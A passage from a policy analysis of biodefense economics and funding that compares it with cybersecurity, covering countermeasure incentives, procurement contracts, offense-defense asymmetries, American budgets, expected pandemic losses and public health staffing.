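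For many biodefense products, the government is also the only large customer. Once the company has spent its $400 million, the government can offer a price barely above the cost of making each dose, and the company does better by accepting than by selling nothing. Managers who expect this may never start developing the product.

The government's interest as a customer also comes and goes, and a drug that takes ten years to develop will outlast at least one presidency. A workshop report from the Center for Global Security Research (2026) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes a boom-and-bust cycle in the White House's interest in biosecurity leadership over nearly 30 years and six administrations. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024) similarly calls the American effort "on-again/off-again".

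The company might hope to recover its costs in an emergency, but that is also when a government has strong reasons to hold the price down. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the American health secretary threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro. Bayer then agreed to sell the government 100 million tablets at 95 cents each, down from $1.77. This helped patients and taxpayers, but it also taught drug companies to expect pressure on prices in an emergency. If similar pressure halves the profit in the example, the expected profit falls to $100 million.

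Factories add another cost. A plant that can make 100 million doses a month in an emergency might sell five million a year in normal times, less than half of one percent of its capacity. If keeping the plant and its staff ready costs $30 million a year for ten years, the company's expected profit before development costs falls to $40 million, while development still costs $400 million.

AI could make development cheaper without making it profitable. If better models halved the cost to $200 million and doubled the chance of success, the company would expect only $80 million back. Even when scientists can design a vaccine quickly, somebody still has to pay for the trials, the factory and the waiting. Scientists can already design the code for an mRNA vaccine within hours of learning a pathogen's genetic sequence, according to a War on the Rocks article by a co-founder of an mRNA advocacy group.

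### Paying before the emergency

In an advance purchase contract, a buyer promises to pay for a product before it is ready. In January 2016 Gavi, an international organization that buys vaccines for poorer countries, agreed to pay Merck $5 million in advance for an Ebola vaccine that no regulator had yet licensed. In return, Merck had to keep 300,000 doses available for trials or emergencies and apply for a license. Health workers gave the vaccine to more than 300,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo during the outbreak of 2018 to 2020. European and American regulators licensed it in late 2019.

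Gavi's $5 million paid for only a small part of this. Canadian government scientists had invented the vaccine, and an American defense agency had supported it before Merck took it on in 2014. The contract solved the later problem of keeping doses ready when almost nobody was buying them.

When a government promises to pay only on delivery, the company bears the risk of development. In 2004 the American government agreed to buy 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine from VaxGen, a small biotechnology company, for $877.5 million. VaxGen had technical problems and missed a deadline to start a clinical trial, and the government canceled the contract in 2006. Larger companies could survive such a loss, but they have more profitable products to develop.

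In 2022 the National Health Service in England began paying Pfizer and Shionogi subscriptions of up to £10 million a year each for access to two antibiotics, regardless of how much it used. Sales are a poor reward for developing a new antibiotic because doctors hold it in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to it. Sales are also a poor reward for developing a drug that may never be needed.

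To cover the hypothetical company's whole shortfall, a subscription would have to pay $180 million a year for ten years if the drug worked. If the government paid half the development cost in advance, $80 million a year would be enough. Ignoring interest, the government's expected cost is $360 million either way. Paying in advance moves much of the risk of failure from the company to the taxpayer, which matters if the company is as small as VaxGen.

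Both kinds of contract depend on the buyer keeping its promises for a decade or more. If a legislature can cancel the funding every year, the incentive is weaker than the headline sum suggests.

### What attack and defense cost

In *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), Casey Aveggio and three co-authors identify five broad asymmetries between attackers and defenders. According to the summary in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, four of them favor the attacker:

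- **Speed.** A pathogen multiplies exponentially, while a vaccine has to go through discovery, testing, approval, manufacture and distribution.
- **Cost.** Making something dangerous is cheap compared with defending a population against it.
- **Range of threats.** An attacker can choose one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or a modified one, while defenders have to prepare for all of them.
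- **Tolerance for failure.** Attackers can fail and try again, but one defensive failure could be catastrophic.

The fifth asymmetry favors defenders, who have more money, better laboratories and open access to science, while attackers must work in secret. According to the summary, this advantage could shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI makes expertise easier to obtain.

The paper's subtitle, *Identifying and Describing High-Level Asymmetries*, suggests that its analysis is qualitative, and the four-to-one count doesn't show how large any of the asymmetries are. The asymmetries also overlap, since defense costs so much partly because defenders have to prepare for many pathogens. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) has a similar list and adds that safety requirements limit defenders but not attackers. For example, a vaccine for healthy people must do very little harm,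 and establishing that takes years of trials.

The summary estimates that synthesizing a pathogen costs perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars. Vaccines for billions of people, stockpiles and response staff cost billions, and much of that spending has to continue indefinitely. If synthesis cost $500,000 and defense cost $5 billion, defense would cost 10,000 times as much.

That ratio compares the cost of one step of an attack with the cost of almost an entire defense, leaving out the attacker's other expenses and failed attempts. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and several years, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s killed nobody. The defender's $5 billion also buys protection against natural epidemics and against more than one attacker. Governments are far richer than terrorist groups, so they might be able to spend 10,000 times as much as an attacker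 and still gain more than they spend.

The cost asymmetry matters more because of who pays. The attacker chooses to spend their own $500,000, but taxpayers fund the $5 billion program, and many of the people it protects live abroad or have not yet been born. Politicians who cut the program can spend the savings immediately. If the chance of an attack is 2 percent a year, they have a 92 percent chance of finishing a four-year term without one. A bank manager who stops checking the bank's software faces the consequences much sooner.

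### Defenses that work against any pathogen

The attacker's wide choice of pathogens matters less if defenders don't need to know which one to expect. An air filter removes particles carrying a new virus as well as those carrying a known one. *The Four Pillars*, an essay on catastrophic biological risks, argues that there are too many possible weapons to prepare for each separately. It recommends protective equipment, physical barriers and sterilization in buildings, detection systems that can find unknown pathogens, and rapid development of countermeasures. Only the development of countermeasures has to wait until scientists have identified the pathogen.

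Patel and colleagues calculate how much of this equipment the United States would need. For a fast-spreading airborne disease, they combine respirators with devices that clean a workplace's air as effectively as replacing all of it 2.5 times an hour. They use the Wells-Riley model, a standard formula in which a person's chance of infection is 1 − e^(−d), where d is the infectious dose inhaled, in units where a dose of one infects about 63 percent of people.

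In a room whose ventilation already replaces the air once an hour, the devices would raise the total to 3.5 air changes an hour and cut the average dose to about 29 percent of what it was. If a worker's chance of infection had been 50 percent, it would fall to 18 percent. A respirator that removes 90 percent of the remaining particles would reduce that chance to about 2 percent.

General-purpose defenses also weaken the claim that defenders must never fail. An epidemic dies out if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, so a defense can let many infections through and still succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American project of the 1980s to intercept nuclear missiles, as a warning that impermeable defenses may be unattainable, but stopping an epidemic doesn't require one. If each patient would otherwise infect three people, one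 measure that cuts transmission by 35 percent lowers the average to almost two, and three such measures together lower it to about 0.8. Reducing transmission doesn't help much against an agent that doesn't pass from person to person, such as anthrax.

Patel and colleagues conclude that these defenses are plausible and that single governments, or possibly philanthropists, could afford them. They describe their analysis as neither precise nor conclusive. They also assume a nearly ideal response, with fast-moving officials and wide public compliance, so that they can judge the equipment separately from the people using it. Their result therefore supports the claim that someone could buy an adequate defense, but it doesn't show whether anyone will or whether people will use it properly.

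Someone also has to turn prototypes into products, and a company that makes a better air cleaner may run out of money before it finds a large customer. Rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* argues that the American agencies responsible for medical countermeasures face unnecessary limits on what their research money can support. It proposes that they regularly look for technologies other than drugs, and consider buying them or paying for factories on standby.

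### How far private motives reach

The strongest objection to calling biodefense a public good is that nearly everybody wants to avoid infection. This motive is in one respect stronger than its equivalent in computing, because a dangerous germ harms the person who catches it, while the owner of an infected computer may hardly notice. People who hear of an outbreak will avoid crowds, buy masks and look for a vaccine without being ordered to.

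People have less to gain from taking precautions once they are infected, even though their precautions then protect more people. Someone who is already ill may lose a week's pay by staying at home, while almost all the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have caught the disease.

Hospitals have good reasons to protect their staff and to stop infections from spreading between patients, so they buy gloves, masks and some isolation rooms, which they use every week. Their own budgets usually don't cover a hundred spare beds for a possible epidemic, because the beds would earn nothing while empty and might be filled by patients from far outside the hospital's usual area if an epidemic came.

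Drug companies profit from vaccines for influenza and other common diseases, and the factories and methods they develop can also serve biodefense at little extra cost. But they lose interest in diseases with no everyday market, such as smallpox, unless a government makes up the missing revenue. Health insurers save money when a vaccine keeps their customers out of hospital this winter, but they have less reason to pay for protection that might matter in twenty years, when many of those customers will have moved to another insurer. A severe pandemic, like a flaw in widely used software, could also cause most of an insurer's customers to file claims at once.

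Employers and building owners may have the most room to do more. An office with 100 workers could spend $10,000 a year on air cleaning and prevent ten ordinary respiratory infections. If each infection would have cost the employer $600 in lost work, the employer would save only $6,000 and wouldn't buy the equipment. If each would also have cost the workers and the people they infect $1,500, the total benefit would be $21,000. At $5,000 a year, the employer would buy the equipment to save money, and everyone would get some protection against a biological attack even if the employer never thought about biodefense.

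Landlords have a weaker incentive to provide clean air, because tenants can't see whether air is clean, just as software buyers can't see whether code is secure. Sensors or a trusted certificate could help landlords charge higher rent for safer buildings.

aghuff, in *The Defender's Advantage*, goes further and argues that synthetic biology can give defenders a speed that attackers can't match. Defenders can work openly and share results, while an attacker has to succeed at something specific in secret. But the argument applies to biotechnology that is "governed and funded well", so it still needs somebody to supply the money.

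Private funding is also likely to come late. During an outbreak, demand for masks, tests and vaccines can far exceed what factories can make. A year earlier, the same buyers had little reason to pay for spare capacity, because each could expect to benefit if somebody else paid for it.

A household can avoid this shortage by buying reusable respirators now. This may be the closest thing in biodefense to a bank protecting its own server, since the same people pay for the equipment, control it and benefit from it. But the household will also need the staff of the local waterworks to have respirators.

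## What is spent on cybersecurity and on biodefense

A bank pays for its own security software, but a water utility would usually need public money to stock respirators for its staff. Checking the second premise, that defenders have money, therefore means looking at company purchases in cybersecurity and government budgets in biodefense. The published totals differ enormously, but they cover different things.

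### What the totals count

In the best-known estimate of cybersecurity spending, the market research firm Gartner (2025) forecast that customers worldwide would spend $213 billion on information security that year. About half was for software, and most of the rest was for services such as consulting and outsourced monitoring. The total covers what organizations buy from suppliers, so it leaves out the wages of their own security staff.

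Biodefense totals are mostly public money, and they vary with how much ordinary health work they include. The broadest recent official count for the United States is the Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023). It lists $12.1 billion for fiscal year 2022 across 16 departments and agencies, including $50 million at NASA. (American budget years below are fiscal years, which start in October of the previous calendar year.) The count excludes classified programs and emergency money for COVID-19. Officials estimated the biodefense share of programs that had several purposes.

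Biodefense spending is much smaller if it includes only programs with no other purpose. Sell and Watson (2013) found that such programs made up only 12 percent, or $835 million, of the $6.69 billion proposed for American civilian biodefense in 2014. The rest also paid for other work, such as general public health and research on common infections.

A budget figure can also be a request, an appropriation or actual spending, and these amounts can differ greatly. The president requests money, Congress appropriates it by law, and an agency commits it through grants and contracts and pays it out over months or years. For 2026 the White House requested $350 million for grants that help state and local health departments prepare for emergencies, according to NACCHO, the association of local health officials. Congress appropriated $735 million. An agency can cancel a grant even after Congress has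 provided the money.

### Who pays for cybersecurity

In the third quarter of 2026, Gartner forecast that cybersecurity spending would rise from $247.5 billion in 2026 to $276.1 billion in 2027, according to Software Strategies Blog. A year earlier, Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues (2025), in *Forecast*, had expected $244 billion for 2026 and $322 billion by 2029. Gartner attributes the growth partly to the increasing use of AI by both attackers and companies.

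The second premise is therefore true of defenders in total, but it is much weaker for a typical defender. If 200 million organizations had shared the $213 billion equally, each would have had about $1,065, which isn't enough to employ a security specialist for a month. In practice, large companies spend far more than that and many small ones spend almost nothing. The total also doesn't measure how much protection the money bought. Spending may have grown partly because the internet became more dangerous and owners had to pay more to stay as safe as they were.

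Governments account for a modest share of cybersecurity spending. President Biden's 2025 budget requested about $13 billion for cybersecurity at civilian agencies and $14.5 billion for the Pentagon's cyber activities. Together these equal about 13 percent of Gartner's total for world cybersecurity spending in 2025, though the comparison is inexact because the government figures include staff and some offensive operations.

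A small part of federal cybersecurity spending helps others protect their own systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns organizations about attacks and advises local governments and the operators of power and water systems. MeriTalk reported that President Trump's 2026 budget proposed cutting CISA's funding by about $491 million, while members of both parties in Congress preferred a cut of $134 million. In April 2026 the agency was still operating on temporary funding.

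The 2027 budget request would cut CISA's funding again, but official documents give different amounts. CyberScoop (2026) found a cut of $707 million in one and $361 million in another, possibly because officials measured from different starting points while the 2026 budget was still unsettled. Cybersecurity Dive reports a cut of $386 million and 867 positions, which would leave 2,865 employees. The $707 million cut would leave CISA with about $2 billion, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s FY27 budget would cut $700M from CISA and kill election security*.

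Even a $707 million cut would equal only about 0.3 percent of world cybersecurity spending in 2025. A bank could replace CISA's advice by hiring a consultant, but a small town's water company may have nobody else to ask. In that case, its cybersecurity depends on yearly federal budget decisions, much as biodefense does.

### American biodefense, program by program

Most civilian biodefense money goes through the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Within HHS, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks diseases and gives preparedness grants to states. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) is in charge of developing, buying and storing countermeasures. The table combines figures from ASPR's final operating plan (ASPR, 2026), its *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* and the CDC budget table.

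| Program | What it pays for | 2025 appropriated | 2026 appropriated | 2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC preparedness grants | State and local health departments | $735 million | $735 million | $350 million |
| Hospital Preparedness Program | Readiness of hospitals for emergencies | $240 million | $240 million | $0 |
| BARDA | Late-stage development of countermeasures | $1,015 million | $1,050 million | $654 million |
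| Project BioShield | First purchases of new countermeasures | $825 million | $850 million | $725 million |
| Strategic National Stockpile | Storing and replacing supplies | $980 million | $1,000 million | $938 million |
| Pandemic influenza | Vaccines, drugs and factories for influenza | $315 million | $308 million | $308 million |

The six programs received about $4.2 billion in 2026, and the request would reduce them to about $3 billion. The true reduction is smaller, because roughly $105 million of the cut to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) only moves salaries to another part of the budget. The request would also raise a separate line, Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense, from $10 million to $327 million. ASPR's total budget would fall by about 10 percent.

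The largest proposed cuts are to the programs that prepare people to use countermeasures. The CDC's preparedness grants now total a little over $2 per American a year and would fall to about $1. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026), from the advocacy group Trust for America's Health, calls for $1 billion instead, or about $3 per American.

Research funding adds a good deal more, but much of it isn't for biodefense. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases receives about $6.5 billion a year, and the 2027 request would cut that to $4.75 billion, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *Federal Science and Public Health Funding Page*. The institute studies HIV, allergies and many other subjects as well as likely biological weapons.

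The Pentagon's biodefense spending is hard to total. The Office of Management and Budget counted $1.3 billion in 2022 and a request for $1.7 billion in 2023, and it doesn't seem to have published a later count. Two of the Pentagon's development budget lines suggest that spending has risen since. One grew from $79 million in 2021 to $290 million in 2025, according to HigherGov's page *Chemical and Biological Defense Program*, and HigherGov lists the other at $233 million in 2025. Both lines also fund defense against chemical weapons, and they are only part of the Pentagon's chemical and biological defense program.

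### International money

The main international organizations have less money than these American programs. The World Health Organization's members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, 21 percent less than its staff had first proposed. That is about $2.1 billion a year for all its work, most of which has little to do with biodefense. The United States, formerly its largest funder, left the organization in January 2026.

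The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) pays for vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics. It sought $3.5 billion for 2022 to 2026, and donors pledged about $1.5 billion at its main fundraising conference. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, gives grants to poorer countries for disease surveillance, laboratories and staff. It awarded $885 million in its first two rounds.

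Adding these amounts to the American totals would count some money twice, because some American money goes to the same organizations. The amounts are also less certain from year to year than a national budget. KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026) notes that a Senate bill released in November would make money for the main HIV programs available for five years and most other global health money for two, but CEPI's for only one. A vaccine typically takes much longer than a year to develop.

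### After anthrax, Ebola and COVID-19

The anthrax letters of 2001 turned biodefense into a large federal program. From 2001 through the 2007 budget, the government spent or allocated over $36 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007*. Only 2 percent of that was for preventing other countries and terrorists from obtaining or using biological weapons. In 2004 Congress also set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, so that companies developing vaccines and treatments could count on a buyer.

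The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted $8.97 billion in requested biodefense funding for 2009, 39 percent more than Congress had appropriated for 2008. The civilian request for 2014 that Sell and Watson examined was over $2 billion lower. Some of the difference comes from what each count includes, but BioShield's ten-year fund had also been used up or expired by then. Congress began funding BioShield one year at a time, which made the program's promises to companies less reliable.

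When Ebola spread in West Africa in 2014, Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency money, mostly for the immediate response. Some regular programs later grew. HHS requested $350 million for BioShield in 2017, and by 2025 BioShield's appropriation was more than twice that.

Emergency funding for COVID-19 was much larger, but the Office of Management and Budget treats it as one-time money outside the regular budget. President Biden tried to sustain some of the increase. His 2023 budget requested $88.2 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness, on top of yearly appropriations. His 2025 budget requested $20 billion, according to ASPR's *FY 2025 President’s Request*. Congress approved neither request.

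ASPR's regular budget rose less than 2 percent in three years, from $3.63 billion in 2023 to $3.69 billion in 2026, while prices rose several times as fast. "Boom and bust" therefore describes emergency money and presidents' requests well, but many of the yearly appropriations have slowly lost value to inflation.

### Cuts, cancellations and new money in 2025 and 2026

Although appropriations stayed steady, agencies also made large changes in how they used the money. In May 2025 HHS canceled a $590 million award to Moderna for developing a bird flu vaccine. In August it began winding down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, which it valued at nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said these vaccines didn't protect well enough against respiratory infections. Many vaccine researchers disagreed, and pointed out that mRNA vaccines are among the fastest to design and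 produce when a new virus appears.

BARDA's appropriation nevertheless rose the following year, from $1,015 million to $1,050 million, so appropriations alone do not reveal the cancellations. The value of a canceled contract is also a poor measure of the loss, because the company may already have received part of the money and the agency may spend the rest on something else. HHS had announced $500 million in May 2025 for a "universal" vaccine program based on whole, inactivated viruses, an older method. Whether the change helped biodefense depends on whether the older method can produce good vaccines quickly enough.

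By May 13, 2026, HHS had also terminated 444 CDC grants to health departments and other recipients, with $5.78 billion not yet paid out, according to Legis1, which cites the Congressional Research Service. Many CDC grants have purposes other than biodefense, so not all of this money is a biodefense cut, but the same health departments would investigate an outbreak. The government's rapid response reserve for infectious diseases still had $541.3 million uncommitted in March 2026.

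Some proposals would increase spending. The CDC's 2027 budget request includes "Biothreat Radar", which would read genetic material at ports of entry to look for dangerous pathogens. This resembles the airport testing that Patel and colleagues recommend.

Congress has so far been less willing to cut than the White House. The House Appropriations Committee proposed an extra $105 million for countermeasures and $184 million for CDC readiness programs in 2027. But it agreed to cut the Hospital Preparedness Program by $237 million, to about $3 million, according to R&D World. None of this was final in late November 2026. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) explains that a temporary law was keeping most programs near their 2026 levels until December 11, and that Democrats, who had just won control of Congress, might prefer to settle the budget in January.

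### Why the ratio doesn't prove underfunding

Gartner's $213 billion for cybersecurity is about 18 times the $12.1 billion that the Office of Management and Budget counted for biodefense, but it covers the whole world in 2025, while the biodefense figure covers only the US government in 2022. Within the federal government, the $27.5 billion requested for cyber activities is a little over twice the biodefense figure. If only 12 percent of the $12.1 billion was purely for biodefense, as in Sell and Watson's analysis, Gartner's figure would be almost 150 times that 12 percent.

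Even if cybersecurity and biodefense spending were measured in the same way, the ratio between them wouldn't show that biodefense needs more money. Every firm needs its own security software or service, while one vaccine design can protect everyone, so sufficient biodefense could cost much less. Some cybersecurity spending may also be wasted, which would make it a poor standard for biodefense spending.

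Biodefense also benefits from spending outside biodefense budgets, because hospitals, drug companies and university laboratories would help respond to an attack. But their ordinary budgets seldom pay for spare beds or spare factory capacity, so counting all of that spending would overstate how prepared a country is.

A better test is to compare the budget with the cost of what the defense requires. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) does this for civilian countermeasures against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. HHS agencies had $6.7 billion for these countermeasures in 2025. ASPR estimates that they will require $66.9 billion from 2025 to 2029, with a shortfall of $33.5 billion if funding stays at the level proposed for 2026. ASPR acknowledges that the money has "never been sufficient" to meet all the requirements.

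The estimate has several weaknesses. The agencies that would receive the money made it, and it ignores competing priorities. It also starts from the president's 2026 request, but Congress appropriated more, and using the final amounts for ASPR's own programs would reduce the shortfall by about $2 billion. About 83 percent of the shortfall is at BARDA and BioShield, where the plan would raise annual spending from $1.8 billion to $13.7 billion in a single year. Finding enough good projects, factories and staff to use almost eight times as much money would be difficult.

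The Alliance for Biosecurity, a coalition of companies that would profit from higher spending, recommended about $4.4 billion in 2027 for BARDA, BioShield, pandemic influenza and the stockpile. That is a little over a third more than the $3.2 billion Congress provided for these in 2026, but much less than the $15.8 billion in ASPR's plan, which is about five times the 2026 amount. The coalition presumably asked for what it thought Congress might approve, while ASPR estimated what would meet every requirement.

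### Spending compared with the expected loss

Another way to judge biodefense spending is to compare it with the expected yearly loss from a severe pandemic, which depends heavily on which losses are counted. Leader's Edge (2025), an insurance magazine, reports that COVID-19 caused about 1.2 million American deaths and $182 billion in additional health claims. If only the claims are counted, a 2 percent yearly chance of such a pandemic is an expected loss of $3.6 billion a year, and the $12 billion that the government counted as biodefense is too much.

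The answer is very different when deaths are counted. If preventing a death is worth $5 million, less than American agencies commonly assume when they evaluate new regulations, 1.2 million deaths are a loss of $6 trillion. At a 2 percent chance per year, the expected annual loss is $120 billion, ten times the spending.

The 2 percent figure is a rough guess. There have been two very deadly, fast-moving pandemics in a little over a century, the 1918 influenza and COVID-19, which is too few to establish a rate. They also give no direct evidence about deliberate attacks or how AI might change the risk. The table shows the expected yearly loss to the United States under a range of assumptions.

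| Chance of a severe pandemic in any year | If it costs $1 trillion | If it costs $6 trillion | If it costs $15 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent | $2 billion | $12 billion | $30 billion |
| 1 percent | $10 billion | $60 billion | $150 billion |
| 2 percent | $20 billion | $120 billion | $300 billion |

Spending of $12 billion a year is six times the smallest expected loss in the table and one twenty-fifth of the largest. All nine figures leave out losses in other countries and the everyday benefits of better public health.

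Whether to spend more depends on how much of the loss the extra money would prevent. If the expected loss is $120 billion a year, a new program that costs $1 billion a year needs to prevent just under 1 percent of it to pay for itself. If the expected loss is $2 billion a year, the program needs to prevent half. A program might achieve the smaller reduction by making a vaccine available a few days sooner, but hardly any single program could cut the loss in half.

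If the Gordon-Loeb model's assumptions hold for a country as well as for a firm, additional spending should not exceed about 37 percent of the remaining expected loss. Closing ASPR's shortfall would take about $11 billion a year from 2027 to 2029, which is within that limit only if the expected loss is above roughly $30 billion, as it is in four of the nine cases in the table. An increase within the limit is still worthwhile only if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs.

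Cyber losses are easier to estimate than pandemic losses because attacks happen every day. The Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. The top of that range is about twice the bottom, whereas the largest loss in the pandemic table is 150 times the smallest. Estimates of ordinary losses can miss a rare disaster, such as an attack that shuts down much of the power grid. Still, a company can compare its security spending with the previous year's incidents, while a legislature deciding on biodefense has no such yearly record.

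### Would more money help without reform?

Some critics of American biodefense think poor organization wastes much of its funding. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) called for a single biodefense budget request with a five-year plan and measures of what each program achieves. It argued that this would expose ineffective programs and duplicated work. *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*, from a working group at CSIS, a Washington research institute, recommends a White House office with authority to coordinate the agencies' biodefense budgets.

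The government's accounts support part of this criticism. In its count of the 2023 request, the Office of Management and Budget couldn't assign $2.9 billion, about a quarter of the total, to any category such as preparedness or surveillance. It also described the categories as dated and overlapping. Without a clearer breakdown of spending, officials will have trouble showing that another billion dollars would make the country safer.

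Poor coordination can also waste money that one agency has spent well. BARDA may pay for years of work on a drug, but the stockpile has to buy the drug, and replace it when it expires, from its own budget. ASPR expects up to 13 products to move from BioShield to the stockpile by 2029 and warns that the stockpile's budget hasn't kept pace. If the stockpile can't afford a product that has no other customers, the product may disappear, and the money spent on developing it would be lost. Raising BARDA's budget without raising the stockpile's would make this problem worse.

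The reply is that the same example also shows a shortage of money. A White House office could notice the problem earlier and might move money from a less useful program, but somebody would still have to pay for the drug. BARDA's record suggests that the present system can turn money into products. By March 2026, BARDA's investments had led to 110 approvals, licenses and clearances from the Food and Drug Administration, up from 86 in January 2024. This count doesn't show whether they were the right products or whether people could get them quickly in an emergency.

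Reform is also harder when funding is unstable. A state health department that may lose half of its preparedness grant next year can't easily sign a five-year laboratory contract or offer a new employee a long-term job. The White House has requested a cut of that size two years in a row, so departments have to plan for one even when Congress rejects it.

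## Public health staff and how much of their work AI could do

A health department with a reliable grant still needs enough staff to use it well. AI could ease a staff shortage by doing some of the work, as it does for system owners under the fourth premise. How much it could do in public health depends on who the staff are and how they spend their time.

### Cybersecurity workers

ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals, publishes the best-known estimates of the cybersecurity workforce. In 2024 it estimated that the world had about 5.5 million cybersecurity workers and needed another 4.8 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber workforce must almost double to meet global talent need*.

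For its 2020 estimate, ISC2 surveyed people who spent at least 25 percent of their time on security, or little more than a day a week, according to Security Magazine's *Study reveals cybersecurity workforce has grown to 3.5 million globally* (2020). The 4.8 million is the difference between the staff that people in the survey said their organizations required and the staff those organizations had, not a count of vacancies.

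ISC2 left the workforce gap out of its next study because participants had become more concerned about a lack of skills than a lack of staff. That study, *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), drew on 16,029 responses. Of the participants, 59 percent had critical or significant skills needs, up from 44 percent a year earlier, while 34 percent said they had the right number of staff. A third of organizations couldn't afford enough staff. Training more specialists wouldn't help these organizations much unless salaries fell, but a cheap AI tool might.

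CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counted 235,786 American cybersecurity job postings in the first nine months of 2026, down 26 percent from the same months of 2025. But demand for cybersecurity workers across the G7 countries grew 9.5 percent in the six months to March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (2026). The two figures cover different places and months. A fall in postings could mean that fewer people are changing jobs, so it doesn't show that AI has replaced anyone.

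Help Net Security describes AI systems taking over the repetitive work of analysts who watch for intrusions, such as sorting alerts and comparing them with reports of known threats. Analysts increasingly supervise the systems and handle the unusual cases.

### Public health workers

The American government has never systematically counted the country's public health workers. *Enumeration 2024* (Leider, Balio and colleagues, 2025) combines surveys from NACCHO and its counterpart for state officials, the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO). It estimates that there were about 239,000 state and local staff in 2022, up from 206,500 in 2019. Most of the increase was temporary staff, and much of the federal money that funded it has expired or will expire in 2027. The workforce was about as large in 2008, when the country had fewer people.

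Before the pandemic, researchers estimated that health departments needed at least 80,000 more staff to provide basic services. Like ISC2's workforce gap, this was a judgment about need, not a count of vacancies.

Many of the 239,000 staff, such as restaurant inspectors, nutritionists and dentists, spend little time on outbreaks. The occupations closest to outbreak work employ far fewer people. The estimates for them below count two half-time jobs as one full-time job.

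| Occupation | State | Local | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health nurses | 8,150 | 21,237 | 29,387 |
| Epidemiologists and statisticians | 4,341 | 2,876 | 7,217 |
| Laboratory workers | 4,200 | 2,092 | 6,292 |
| Emergency preparedness workers | 1,196 | 2,272 | 3,468 |
| Information technology specialists | 849 | 2,161 | 3,009 |

The United States has over 3,300 local health departments and, on average, less than one local epidemiologist or statistician for each. Large cities employ several, so many departments have none. The median local department has 20 staff, and a quarter have 12 or fewer.

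The CDC and the Health Resources and Services Administration employed about 14,000 people, not counting contractors. Including every federal body that does some public health work would raise the total to 237,000.

Dividing ISC2's 5.5 million by any of these numbers would mean little, because ISC2 counted workers worldwide, while Leider and colleagues counted only one country's government staff and left out hospitals and drug companies.

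### Turnover and vacancies

The main survey of public health workers is the Public Health Workforce Interests and Needs Survey (PH WINS). Its 2024 round went to nearly 160,000 state and local employees, and 56,595 replied (Mammoth Times, 2025). Earlier rounds showed that nearly half of 2017 employees had left their agencies by 2021.

Turnover has also left many departments with fairly new emergency planners. NACCHO (2026) found that half of local preparedness coordinators had less than six years' experience, the highest share since its surveys began in 2015. Only 30 percent worked on preparedness full time. Even so, 57 percent of departments rated themselves completely prepared for a pandemic. Only 41 percent of the departments invited to the survey took part.

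Health departments can reduce their vacancies by eliminating the positions instead of filling them. In July 2026 the health department in Snohomish County, Washington, where the first known American COVID-19 patient lived, announced that it would eliminate 17 positions to close a deficit of nearly $2 million. Eleven were vacant or about to be, according to The Daily Herald's *Snohomish County Health Department makes cuts to address $2M deficit* (2026). The other six included a disease intervention specialist, who typically interviews patients and traces their contacts. The department expected it might investigate fewer food poisoning cases.

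### Losses at the CDC and in the White House

The CDC had an estimated 12,705 civil service employees in March 2025 and about 8,895 working in May 2026, a fall of 30 percent. The estimate, reported in CBS News' *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency*, compares union records with a government staff directory, and the employees' union confirmed it. It leaves out contractors and the uniformed US Public Health Service. More people retired or resigned than were laid off. Layoffs account for less than a quarter of the fall, even counting people still on paid leave because of a court order.

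Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026) reports a similar loss of about 3,600 people, or 28 percent, since the end of fiscal year 2024. Congress kept the CDC's funding almost level during this time. Trust for America's Health concludes that money can't restore a program without staff to run it and administer its grants.

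The center that handles Ebola and other emerging diseases lost a smaller share of its staff, about 17 percent or nearly 300 people, according to New York Times reporting quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump and RFK Jr.'s Gutting of CDC 'Should Terrify Everyone,' Advocates Say*. Replacing anyone is harder because the CDC also lost 98 percent of its human resources staff, according to the union, cited in Mother Jones' *Union* (2026).

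The CDC made 95 new hires from January to July 2026. The union says this equals 16.5 percent of layoffs, according to The Pulse of NH's *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts*. It equals 2.5 percent of the total loss of 3,810 working employees. HHS says the CDC continues to meet its responsibilities while "strategically hiring".

The White House has lost staff who coordinate the agencies. President Biden's biosecurity team had up to 30 experts. Under President Trump, at times nobody has worked exclusively on biosecurity, according to Washington Post reporting cited in The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Embarrassing Bioweapon Reversal Exposed*. The White House calls its commitment to biological safety "clear and ongoing".

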